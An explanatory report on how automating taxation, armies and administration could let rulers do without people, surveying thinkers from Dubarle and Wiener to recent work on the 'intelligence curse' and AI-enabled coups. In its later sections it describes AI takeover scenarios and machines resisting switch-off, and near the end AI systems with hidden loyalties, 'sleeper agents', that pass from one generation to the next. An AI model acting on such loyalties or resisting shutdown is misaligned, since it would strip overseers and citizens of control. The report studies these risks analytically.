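# Could governments replace people with machines? State automation and the risk of human disempowerment

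## What it would mean for machines to displace people

Every government today depends on human work. People earn the income it taxes, serve in its army and police, staff its offices and sit as judges in its courts. In a democracy, they also choose its leaders. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could allow machines to take over most of this work. The question is whether a government could collect revenue, keep order, fight wars and administer a country with almost no human staff, and who would then hold power.

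Suppose that a country's farms, factories and software firms run themselves, so that the government gets most of its revenue from taxing a few dozen companies and very little from taxing wages. Software assesses the company tax and pays out pensions. Drones patrol the streets, autonomous weapons guard the border, and a program rules on disputes over benefits. There may still be a cabinet, with a few hundred technicians under it. This description leaves open whether the inhabitants are rich or destitute, whether the cabinet is in full command or approves whatever the software proposes, and whether the country still holds elections. These questions are easy to confuse, so the terms need some care.

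AI systems today can complete long professional tasks in software and research. No state, however, runs without people.

### What people supply, and the leverage it gives them

Money is the most basic thing that people supply to a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) puts the share of US output that goes to pay for labour at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. A government that taxes wages, and the spending they make possible, has a reason to want people healthy, trained and at work. Workers can also strike, and taxpayers can stop cooperating, since tax collection relies more on voluntary compliance than on constant coercion. No single taxpayer has enough leverage to bargain with the treasury, but a government that ruins its workforce loses much of its own income.

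Soldiers and police officers have stronger leverage, because they can refuse orders when a government most needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks. First, a government that badly harms the population from which it recruits risks a security force that overthrows it or stands aside while others do. Second, a unit or an individual can refuse a particular order. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies the point to dictatorships. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that needing people to carry out repression limits how repressive a dictatorship can be, because there is often a point past which people refuse to be inhumane. He fears a world with too few "fingers on the button", where one person or a handful could run a drone army without anybody else's cooperation. In a later essay, he allows that a fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction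 today", but argues that professionally trained humans are more likely than such an army to object to illegal orders.

Refusal is unreliable. People staffed every regime that has committed genocide, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that human institutions have produced abhorrent results. They claim only that a regime that needs people remains vulnerable to them, and eventually collapses if it fails to support basic human needs.

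Officials and judges nearly always have some discretion in how they apply rules to cases. An official can delay carrying out a cruel instruction or interpret it narrowly, and a judge can rule against the government. The same discretion lets officials take bribes and build their own power bases, which is partly why machines appeal to rulers. If someone controls them successfully, AI systems do not form independent power bases or defy authority out of personal conviction.

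Voters have leverage by law, whether or not the state needs anything from them, so a person who has lost every other role can still have influence by voting. But a vote matters only if officials count it, courts uphold the result, and the people with weapons accept it. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because the state relies on their labour and thinking. They suspect that implicit influence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a state without it. The claim that states serve people largely because they need their taxes, labour and obedience, which this report calls the dependence argument, is disputed.

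### Displacement and disempowerment

Displacement happens when machines take over a role that people held. Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and it can happen even to people who live well. A payroll clerk whose department retires her on a pension once software can do her job has been displaced. She has lost some income and perhaps some standing, but she is far from disempowered, because she still votes, owns her flat, and can sue her old employer or join a political party. A conscript in a dictatorship is disempowered without being displaced, since he does a job that the state cannot do without but has almost no say in anything.

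*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a society is not disempowered merely because it delegates work to machines, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the machines, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, instead defines disempowerment by whether individual users still perceive the world accurately and judge and act by their own values. Losing a skill does not count if those abilities remain intact. A country's people could keep these abilities and still have no influence over their government.

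The clerk's case does not obviously extend to a whole society. Her vote counts partly because other people still have the jobs of counting it and enforcing the result. If machines also displaced the soldiers, officials and taxpayers, everyone would be in her position, and no people would be left to do those jobs. Her rights might still hold, out of habit or because the machines upheld the constitution. But her comfortable retirement is not evidence that they would, because she has always lived among people who could refuse to do their jobs.

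### Power over others and power to act

The word "power" is also ambiguous, and the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) analyzes this ambiguity in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He writes about AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves gain control against the will of the people who run them, and so disempower humanity. He mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire a great deal of power and asks what would follow for people.

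Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. It can be legitimate, and Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who sets the team's training and positions with the players' consent and for their good. He calls it domination only when it is illegitimate. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales focuses on the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friendships and some meaning, and calls its loss incapacitation. He adds a collective loss, disenfranchisement, in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation.

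Given this distinction, machines could gain power without people losing any. The argument that people must lose power, because one party's gain is always another's loss, confuses two meanings of the word. Domination takes power from someone else, but power-to need not. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain as well. On the usual account, AI systems would chiefly seek power-to, in the form of things like money and technology that help with almost any goal. Similarly, a ministry that replaces its tax clerks with software becomes better able to collect revenue, and no citizen loses power for that reason alone.

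When one actor gains power-to, other people can still lose theirs. Gaining it may use up limited resources, such as land, and the actor may later dominate people or change the world in ways that leave them fewer options.

Bales argues that an AI system would have a reason to command people only if it could overpower them and still either wanted their labour or feared their interference. He calls this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. Weaker systems could not dominate anybody, and much stronger ones would have little to gain from trying. Even inside the zone, trade may serve the system better than force, because people who are attacked tend to retaliate. People whom machines had fully displaced would have no labour worth commanding, but an AI system would also have one less reason to avoid harming them. If it had an insatiable need for resources, it could take what they live on without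 ever giving them an order.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems are far more capable than people and pursue vast, open-ended goals without concern for human welfare, but he regards the existing arguments for those premises as speculative. His conclusion applies to AI systems seizing power, not to people using machines to seize power over other people, a possibility he mentions but sets aside.

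### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People can stay well off while controlling less and less of what happens around them, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs.

Relative displacement can go unnoticed when people are getting richer. Suppose people command 90 of the 100 units that an economy produces, and output then grows to 1,000 units while their share falls to 20%. They now command 200 units, more than twice what they had, while AI systems, or whoever controls them, command the other 800, up from 10.

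In a state, relative disempowerment might look like good government. Crime falls, services work, and elections still take place. But ministers rely on AI systems to work out what to enact, how to word it and even what the existing law is, and protest has little effect because the state no longer needs the protesters' cooperation. Under absolute disempowerment, the state treats people as a threat or a nuisance, and its laws are too intricate for any person to follow. In the economy, machines outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even as the economy booms by traditional measures.

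Relative disempowerment need not leave people badly off. Bales imagines humanity flourishing and keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, and he concedes that some people would not call this disempowerment at all. The more serious worry seems to be whether such a situation would last. People who live comfortably but cannot influence anything keep their comforts only as long as someone else allows it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who lose enough influence may become unable even to preserve themselves. If they are right, relative disempowerment is a stage on the way to something worse. It might be tolerable if some arrangement could guarantee people's share for good.

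### Rule by a few, loss of human control, and extinction

People often use "machines taking over" to describe three different outcomes. Power concentration means a few people gain control at the expense of everyone else. Loss of human control means no person or group can effectively steer what the state does. Extinction means no humans are left.

Power can be concentrated in one person without humans losing control of machines. If a president replaces his army and police with drones that obey him, maintained by forty engineers, he can cancel the next election without any soldiers or police officers left to refuse his orders. The country's ten million inhabitants then have no say in how it is run. Yet the president still controls the drones, which stop enforcing a curfew when he ends it and shut down when he tells them to. Humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because he counts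 the whims of a single dictator as human influence. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it in a situation where another has lost it.

The president stays in charge because his drones are well aligned with him, though this does not protect anyone else. An AI system is aligned to the degree that it follows the wishes of the people its makers meant it to serve. A misaligned system pursues something else. If misaligned drones seized the country and the president could not stop them, power concentration would have become AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to institutions, so an economy or a state can be more or less aligned with what people want.

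Human control could also lapse without a takeover. Ministers might accept the software's advice year after year until they and their staff could no longer work out an alternative or carry one out. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which suggests testing whether such a cabinet can choose a different policy and get it. They also distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing influence over the world, and argue that disruption by AI could be enough to deprive people of their influence even if no AI system gained control. Sienicki and Sienicki consider the loss permanent disempowerment once people have no realistic means of restoring their influence, and this could happen amid material prosperity.

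The claim that humanity would go extinct needs a separate argument. People live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster, so Sienicki and Sienicki require any case for extinction to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. The fact that machines administer a country would not explain this. Bales does see a connection, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the decisions that affect its survival, and that safeguard would be lost if AI systems without that concern made those decisions instead.

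## Early arguments about government by machine, 1948 to 2014

The idea that machines might govern people is almost as old as the electronic computer. On 28 December 1948, the French newspaper *Le Monde* published an article on "the governing machine" by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian with a keen interest in logic. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, published about two months earlier, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. At the time, almost no machines that would now count as computers existed. Dubarle's full text appears in *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre.

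### Governing by calculation

Dubarle began with the speed of the new American calculating machines. They filled more than a hundred square metres and could calculate a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days. Dubarle thought this probably mattered more than the atomic bomb. He also listed other machines that engineers had built or might soon build. Anti-aircraft devices already predicted where a plane would be when the shell arrived. One machine would let blind people read print by ear, and another would compile bibliographies from all the world's libraries. Others might run a postal cheque centre and later a bank, or beat any chess player of average strength. All of these machines collect data, solve a set problem and, where necessary, carry out the solution.

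Half of this list came from Wiener. *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010) traces the bibliography and postal machines to an article by Louis Couffignal, a French computing pioneer who modelled his calculating machine on an office of human clerks. French engineers thought of the computer as a tool for running organisations, so it was easy to imagine one running the state.

Dubarle's argument for that step depends on the anti-aircraft device and the chess player. Large groups of people behave with some statistical regularity, as markets and public opinion do. A machine could collect figures on production and trade, take account of people's average reactions and the measures the government could adopt, and estimate what would probably happen next. Its forecast would be uncertain, but so is the anti-aircraft device's estimate of the most probable position of a pilot who knows he is under fire.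 Chess showed that a machine could also choose a good move. Dubarle connected prediction and choice through game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. He treated government as a game with a great many players and incomplete rules.

The state would be the best-informed player in every field and the only one coordinating everyone else's decisions. Others would face a choice that Wiener translated as "either immediate ruin, or planned co-operation". Suppose a grain merchant plans to hold back his stock until the price rises. A state that predicts this can sell its own grain first. Without any threats or police, the merchant must then either sell, as the state wants, or lose money by waiting.

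Dubarle also saw a serious obstacle. The rules of this game change while people play it, partly because they react to the latest result. If farmers hear a forecast of a wheat shortage, they may plant more wheat and make the forecast false. His own example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's election as US president. He thought only two conditions could make prediction stable. In the first, most people are unaware of what is going on, and a few well-informed players can exploit this and even organise ways to keep them unaware. In the second, most people willingly leave decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges.

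Either way, a few people would have power over the rest. Dubarle feared an enormous world state in which the "statistical happiness" of the masses could rest only on deliberate injustice. He thought anyone who saw such a state clearly would find it worse than hell. He gave no date for the machine, saying only that it would not come in the very near future. By September 1950 he was much calmer. Triclot reports that he wrote in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

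His machine would displace very few people. It would make up for the failings of politicians, but merchants would still trade and farmers would still grow wheat. The state would still need their cooperation and would have a better way of getting it.

### Who would hold the machine

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) quoted Dubarle at length and then disagreed with him about where the danger lay. In the revised edition of 1954, he feared that governing machines "may be used by a human being or a block of human beings" who want more power over everyone else. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, with less than a thousandth of a person's capacity for independent, purposeful behaviour. In the earlier *Cybernetics*, he had called it "a very slight hope" that the benefits of the new science would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power.

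Wiener doubted that a machine could rule, because it could not account for how varied people and their situations are. He thought it could dominate only a society in which the statistical differences between individuals had disappeared, and he was glad that no society had reached that state. But a ruler might make the population more predictable instead of improving the machine, and both of Dubarle's conditions for stability would make people more predictable. Wiener also feared that leaders might adopt political techniques as narrow and indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them.

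Wiener thought something of the kind was already happening on both sides of the Cold War. American government agencies wanted to apply game theory to military purposes, and he saw strong signs that the Soviet Union was studying it too. Each side had a mechanical technique suited to a machine-like group of policymakers, though neither had a single machine that made policy. Wiener regarded armies, corporations and government bureaus as machines of "flesh and blood" whenever they used people as cogs rather than as responsible human beings. On this view, a human staff is not much of a safeguard, because people who have learned to act as parts of a machine may carry out an order as reliably as a machine made of metal. Expecting soldiers and officials to refuse cruel orders means assuming that they have kept some independence.

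Wiener thought people might lose control of machines that could learn. He gave the example of a chess program that can learn and whose designer has not built in the rules of chess as fixed constraints. Such a program might turn without warning into a machine that does something else entirely. More generally, a machine that learns will not necessarily make the decisions that people would have made or would accept, so it could be misaligned even if its owner bought it for a harmless purpose.

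The British mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) imagined a machine that started out simple and learned from a schoolmaster. The teacher would know nothing of its inner workings but would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would record its past choices and their results, and use this record to make new choices. Turing thought that once the method worked, machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

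Wiener cited the same novel for nearly the opposite purpose. He read Butler's conquering machines as a figure of speech and argued that the danger came from what people did with machines. The two men were partly describing different machines, since Wiener meant those of his own day and Turing asked what would follow if much better ones were possible. Both could be right at different times, because a government might use crude machines to control its people and later lose control of more capable ones.

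Turing states his conclusion in one sentence. He does not say why the machines would want control or how they would get it, and a machine that plays chess and types remarks has no obvious way to command a police force. He discusses displacement briefly, but only to suggest that intellectuals would probably be wrong to fear for their jobs, since they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. The talk does not say when machines might take control, but *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) quotes him as calling the prospect "remote" but "not astronomically remote", and as expecting it within a thousand years if it came at all.

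### Arms races, drift and a tiny elite

By 1980, governments were using computers for routine administration. In *Le Monde* that October, Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the school that trains France's senior officials, counted 120,000 automated files in the country and wrote that the average French person appeared in two hundred of them. He argued that governing machines made the people who held them more efficient but no wiser. Slow paperwork had often let people slip through gaps in the rules, which computers were now closing. Kalfon wondered whether these gaps had been real liberties or only conveniences. Either way, people were losing some protection that no official had decided to take away.

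The British engineer Kevin Warwick put more weight on competition in *March of the Machines* (1997). He argued that arms races would put states under pressure, which they would find hard to resist, to give robotic weapons more and more autonomy, presumably because an army that waited for human approval might lose to one that did not. Businesses also had economic reasons to automate. Even if machines did not seek power at first, some might modify themselves in ways that produced a "will to survive", and those would be the most likely to resist being switched off. Warwick considered a machine takeover almost inevitable. The book's blurb promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years, which did not happen, and robots more intelligent than people within ten to fifty years, or between 2007 and 2047.

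Two Russian reviewers, V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva, replied that if some machines rebelled, people could use other machines against them. That would work if some machines stayed loyal, but the government would still depend on machines for its survival. Their reply therefore does not resolve Warwick's concern that military competition makes this dependence hard to avoid.

The best-known early statement of the political problem was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quotes it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy had come across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found it troubling before he learned who had written it. He calls Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but admits that he saw some merit in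 the reasoning.

Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people, so no human work is necessary. People must then either let the machines make all the decisions or keep control over the machines. In the first case, he expects people to let machines make one decision after another because the results are better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized. Eventually, he argues, the decisions needed to keep society running will be too complex for anyone to make intelligently, and people will depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would be suicide.

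If people keep control of the machines, Kaczynski writes, ordinary people may control their own cars and computers, but a tiny elite will control the large systems. He says that this is already true today, but that two things will change. The elite will have better techniques for controlling everyone else, and it will no longer need their work, so the masses will be "a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite may exterminate them, while a more humane one may use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they die out. A soft-hearted elite will feed everyone, give them wholesome hobbies and "treat" anyone dissatisfied. Kaczynski compares people in this last case to domestic animals, who may be happy but are not free. This is an extreme form of relative disempowerment.

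Kaczynski's two outcomes are less separate than he suggests. An elite that controlled all the large systems would face the same complex decisions as everyone else and have the same reason to let machines make them. It could dispense with the masses and then lose control itself. Kaczynski also assumes that a tiny elite already runs every large system, so he never asks whether voters or courts could control the machines. Readers who think elections constrain governments today have less reason to accept that only an elite could keep control.

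Joy himself was more worried about self-replicating technologies, such as engineered organisms and microscopic machines, which might let individuals or small groups cause enormous destruction. He also thought that by 2030 computers would probably be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might make an intelligent robot possible. In reply, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled the nuclear forecasts of the 1950s. By their account, futurists predicted a small nuclear plant in every house when industrial plants were barely past the design stage, while pessimists expected an apocalypse. The example is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it does not settle whether an elite would need people if the machines did arrive.

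Joy also quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought governments could tax the work of robots to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while, but he still expected robots to replace humanity in the end.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

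Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, connected these fears to rulers' dependence on soldiers. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) argued that the greatest risks of AI are political, not technical. Critics at the time asked whether autonomous weapons could be trusted with decisions to kill. Hibbard expected these weapons to eventually become more precise than human soldiers. He thought the larger long-term problem was that military AI could allow a small group to rule by force "without needing the cooperation of citizen soldiers". A country's leaders might be tempted to use a robot army against their own government. He pointed out that security planners judge a threat by capabilities as well as intentions. By that standard, a robot army that could carry out a coup is a threat even if its current commanders are decent people.

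Hibbard also expected people to lose their economic roles. He wrote that, possibly within a few decades, only people who owned intelligent machines or had technologically enhanced minds would be economically viable. He cited a worldwide fall in labour's share of income over the previous thirty years, although Kulveit and colleagues report a steady US share. He expected wealthy people to buy greater intelligence and use it to gain more wealth, until the most capable minds used languages that ordinary people could not learn. In the scenario he considered most likely, those minds would be compassionate and would meet everyone's physical needs, but most people would have no say in the future. He cited Kurzweil's estimate of 2029 for human-level AI but warned that the date was hard to predict.

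His remedy was to build AI systems that learn what people value and act on it, and his mathematics shows who such a system would serve. In simplified form, the system chooses actions to maximise

U = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where u₁ is the value that the first person places on an outcome, c₁ is the weight the system gives that person, and the weights add up to 1. In the version Hibbard favours, all n people have the same weight, 1/n, and a further adjustment gives more importance to improving the lives of the least satisfied. But a private owner could set the weights differently. If one shareholder has a weight of 0.9, another has 0.1 and everyone else has zero, the system will ignore harm to everyone else unless one of the two shareholders cares about it. A dictator would have a weight of 1.

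Hibbard wrote that a system based on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. This is plausible if the system counts everyone's values equally, but not if it counts only the ruler's, and the people who control its development decide which kind to build. Hibbard therefore wanted the law to treat AI designers and managers as representatives of all humanity and to make their work open to the public. He admitted that the temptation to cheat would be intense.

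### What the early arguments left out

Later writers developed most of these fears more fully. One account describes an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power with the help of AI instead of human supporters. Another describes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as machines replace them, without any single seizure of power.

| Author | Who would hold power | Date given | Closest later account |
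|---|---|---|---|
| Dubarle, 1948 | The state and a few privileged leaders | Not the very near future | Power concentration |
| Wiener, 1950 | People who use machines to control others | Partly under way already | Power concentration |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines | "At some stage" | AI takeover |
| Warwick, 1997 | Machines | 2007 to 2047, for robots more intelligent than people | AI takeover |
| Kaczynski, in Joy, 2000 | Machines or a tiny elite | None; Joy gives 2030 for intelligent robots | Gradual disempowerment or power concentration |
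| Hibbard, 2014 | A small group with robot soldiers | None for a coup; perhaps a few decades for the loss of economic roles | AI-enabled coups |

Dubarle and Wiener described rulers who controlled people more tightly but still needed them. Turing and Warwick wrote about machines and said little about how a state works, so we cannot use their arguments to predict which institutions would fail or in what order. Kaczynski saw that people might become unnecessary. His claim that they would then be a burden assumes that their usefulness had protected them until then, but he gives no evidence that it had. In his account, whether the masses survive depends on the elite's temperament, which could have been just as true when the elite needed their work.

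Hibbard came closest to explaining how usefulness gives people power, because he saw that a ruler who needs soldiers has to keep their cooperation. But he did not apply this reasoning to workers and taxpayers. He treated mass unemployment as a problem of income, education and social unrest, and did not ask whether a government that no longer needed its people's work would listen to them less. Moravec saw that a state could live on taxes from robots, but he took for granted that it would spend the money on people. None of these writers had a theory of why states spend money on people now, which we need to judge whether such a state would do so.

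## The view that rulers could do without the people they rule

More recent writers do have such a theory: the dependence argument. Its supporters rarely set out the steps separately, but it seems to need four premises:

1. To stay in power, rulers need money, armed force and administration, and today they can get these only from large numbers of people.
2. People can withhold what rulers need, and this is a large part of why states serve them.
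3. Machines could supply the money, force and administration instead, and would obey the few people who controlled them.
4. Once rulers no longer needed people, nothing else (law, elections, conscience) would reliably make them go on serving people.

On this view, if machines took over the work of the state, a few people could rule everyone else, who would have no way to make them share power.

Rulers today clearly need other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the AI strategy research institute Forethought, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads some power through society. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto give North Korea as an extreme case in an essay for *The Economist*, also published in Hindustan Times as *Two scholars ask whether democracy can survive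 if AI does all the jobs*. They argue that a North Korean farmer has almost no power over the state, but the state still has to feed its people because it could not function otherwise.

The other premises are easier to doubt. Only historical evidence can show how far states' need for people explains their behavior. Whether machines would obey is partly a technical question, and if they did not, rulers could expect to lose control as well. The fourth premise does not follow from the second, because even if states came to serve people because they needed them, law and habit might keep them doing so after that need ended.

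### Taxpayers and workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), which gives the fullest account of the financial incentives, argues that a government or company cares about ordinary people for two reasons. They bring in taxes or profits, and they affect whether it keeps its power, either by voting or by threatening the regime. The need for revenue gives most modern states a reason to do more than keep workers healthy and trained, because roads, fair courts, free speech and new businesses also make citizens more productive.

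Suppose a government spends $150,000 educating a girl who later pays $400,000 in tax. Her education is a good investment even if the government doesn't care about her welfare. Now suppose software does the job she would have had. The government can tax the company that runs the software, but it collects the same amount whether or not she went to school, so it no longer gets a financial return on educating her.

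Drago and Laine use the same argument to answer the claim that some jobs are safe because customers will always want a human. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but a government that gets nothing back from educated workers has one less reason to pay for schools.

Replacing workers also makes strikes useless, since a strike pressures a government only by stopping work it needs. Douglas and Duvenaud expect lobbying and protest to weaken too, because much of their force comes from economic power.

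Public accounts should show some of this as it happens. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They say a sign that their prediction is coming true will be other countries' accounts starting to look like these, with taxes on AI companies in place of oil. The share of revenue from such sources would be a good measure of how little a government depends on its people's earnings, but a poor guide to how it treats them, because Norway and the Congo have similar shares and treat their people very differently.

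### Soldiers and police

In *46*, an episode of a podcast about AI, Davidson talked with Filan (2025) about soldiers' power to overthrow a ruler as well as to refuse orders. He drew on Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to avoid fighting one another and so try to be on the winning side. A regime that most of its soldiers dislike can survive as long as each of them expects the others to defend it. If that expectation changes, the regime can fall even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

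People who seize power still have to run the country. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back after discontent spread through society. Its soldiers were part of that society, and the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would change this, because new rulers could use it to replace the people who would not cooperate.

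Refusal matters most in established democracies. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so a president who wanted their help in breaking the law would probably not get it. Davidson told Filan that Donald Trump had already had some friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests.

A robot soldier would follow the priorities its designers gave it. If they put the ruler's orders first, it would not refuse them, and there would be no armed people who could shift their support to someone else. The ruler might not need to kill anyone. Davidson expects that a president with loyal drones would use as little force as possible, since he would still want people to think his government was legitimate. The drones could make protesters go home, and people would gradually learn that nothing could stop him. Douglas and Duvenaud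 think that mass surveillance and autonomous drones could make even revolution, the last resort, unworkable.

Drago and Laine are less sure that robot armies would make coups easier. A plotter would need fewer people to go along with an order, but code can restrict what an army does more tightly than social norms can. For example, a parliament could insist on drones that will not operate inside the country unless a court and two ministers approve. Human soldiers' consciences and families already act as a safeguard, but someone would have to build one into a robot army, and the ruler might be able to stop them.

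### Officials and courts

A leader who wants more power than the law allows also needs help from civil servants and political allies. Davidson told Filan that this limits how openly a leader can grab power, since he needs an ideology or an excuse that his supporters can rally behind. Many officials also have ethical standards that would stop them from helping with things like extreme surveillance. An AI system trained to follow the leader's instructions would be far less likely to refuse, and the leader would not have to give it an excuse.

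Forethought is especially concerned about bodies meant to check the government, such as electoral commissions. An election official who refuses to alter a result may be the only person preventing a president from taking a third term. Once software counts the votes, the president needs only the cooperation of whoever controls it.

Judges could keep their jobs and still lose their power. Forethought notes that if a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the legislature and the executive, people would not defer to it and the army would be unlikely to support it. A reasonable ruling also depends on other people's support. If a judge orders a ministry to restore a pension it stopped unlawfully, the order today goes to clerks, some of whom would obey the court even if the minister told them not to. If software pays the pensions and takes its instructions from the minister, the order has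 no effect unless the designers made the software obey courts as well. Replacing the judge with a program would also remove an independent opinion about what the law requires.

### The slow route: losing the reason to serve

Power could become concentrated in a few people's hands without anyone planning it. Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to replace more and more senior people, because any company that held back would lose to its competitors. Governments would come under similar pressure. To pay everyone a basic income, they would have to tax AI companies heavily, and a country that did this could fall behind its rivals. At each step, the government would get less of its revenue from people's work and have less reason to spend money on its people.

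Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, which live mainly on rents such as oil income rather than on taxes. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its wells, army and ministries, but with AI, machines could do all of that work. Rulers of oil states also have a long-term reason to develop other industries and the people to work in them, because oil runs out, while AI would not run out and would keep improving.

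Douglas and Duvenaud write that democratic governments now depend on their citizens for money, but if everyone lived on a basic income funded by AI, citizens would depend on the government instead. The American revolutionaries demanded no taxation without representation, and Douglas and Duvenaud suggest that there is also no representation without taxation. In Saudi Arabia, for example, citizens receive health care, education and subsidies from the state but have no meaningful political power.

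An obvious reply is that people in a democracy could vote for a larger share. If machines displaced most workers, most voters would want this and would have plenty of time for politics. Douglas and Duvenaud answer that governments seldom extended the vote on principle. Groups usually got it because they already had economic influence, in exchange for military service, or through revolution. They conclude that the vote has been "less a source of political power than a symptom of it". But even if this history is right, the vote may outlast its original causes. A government would still have to take it away or make it meaningless, and voters would have some time to resist while soldiers and officials were still human.

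Those who make this case do not claim that neglect is certain. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, greater wealth and better technology, and incentives. They expect AI to destroy the incentives, but also to add to the wealth and technology and to affect the ideas in complicated ways. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago said that losing the incentive does not guarantee that governments will stop caring. The best case he and Laine describe resembles a much richer but more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but almost nobody can rise by their own efforts.

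Rentier states differ widely. Oman's rulers used oil money to expand public services, while those of Equatorial Guinea kept it for a small circle. Political scientists quoted by Drago and Laine think rulers in such states make policy according to threats to their own survival. If so, the comparison with oil may be too optimistic, because a ruler who pays for hospitals to keep his people quiet would have less reason to do so once he had an army of drones.

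### The fast route: seizing power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a single person could use AI to stage a coup, which would be much more sudden, even in an established democracy. In his conversation with Filan, Davidson distinguished military coups, in which members of the armed forces take over, from executive coups, in which a country's leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Mature democracies have been very resistant to military coups but less so to executive ones. Both kinds currently require a great many helpers.

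Forethought assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It says such systems are far beyond the AI of 2025, but that many researchers and industry leaders think they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. It identifies three things that would make a coup more likely if such systems existed.

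One is a staff of AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. The authors do not expect this by default, since there would be pressure to make the systems follow the law, but they describe how it could happen without anybody intending a coup. In one scenario, tension with a rival country is rising and the military is rushing to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Davidson told Filan that such an army would go against the clear intention of the US Constitution, but that he could not be confident the text forbids it, because its framers never considered robot soldiers.

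AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the law and the public while really serving one person. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk. AI systems will probably help to design their successors, so a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually reach systems that governments and armies use. Forethought cites experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", AI systems that conceal their real aims until they can act on them. These experiments are evidence that a system can have a hidden aim, but much weaker evidence that anyone could get such a system past the tests an army would run before trusting it with weapons.

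The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. This could matter even if no army or ministry had automated its work. Forethought gives several reasons to expect such a gap. The most advanced systems are increasingly expensive to develop, governments may merge the leading projects for security reasons, and companies may withhold dangerous capabilities from the public and even from most of their own staff. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead could also become a very large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after that research is fully automated, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A company four months ahead would then have an advantage like that of ChatGPT over GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier.

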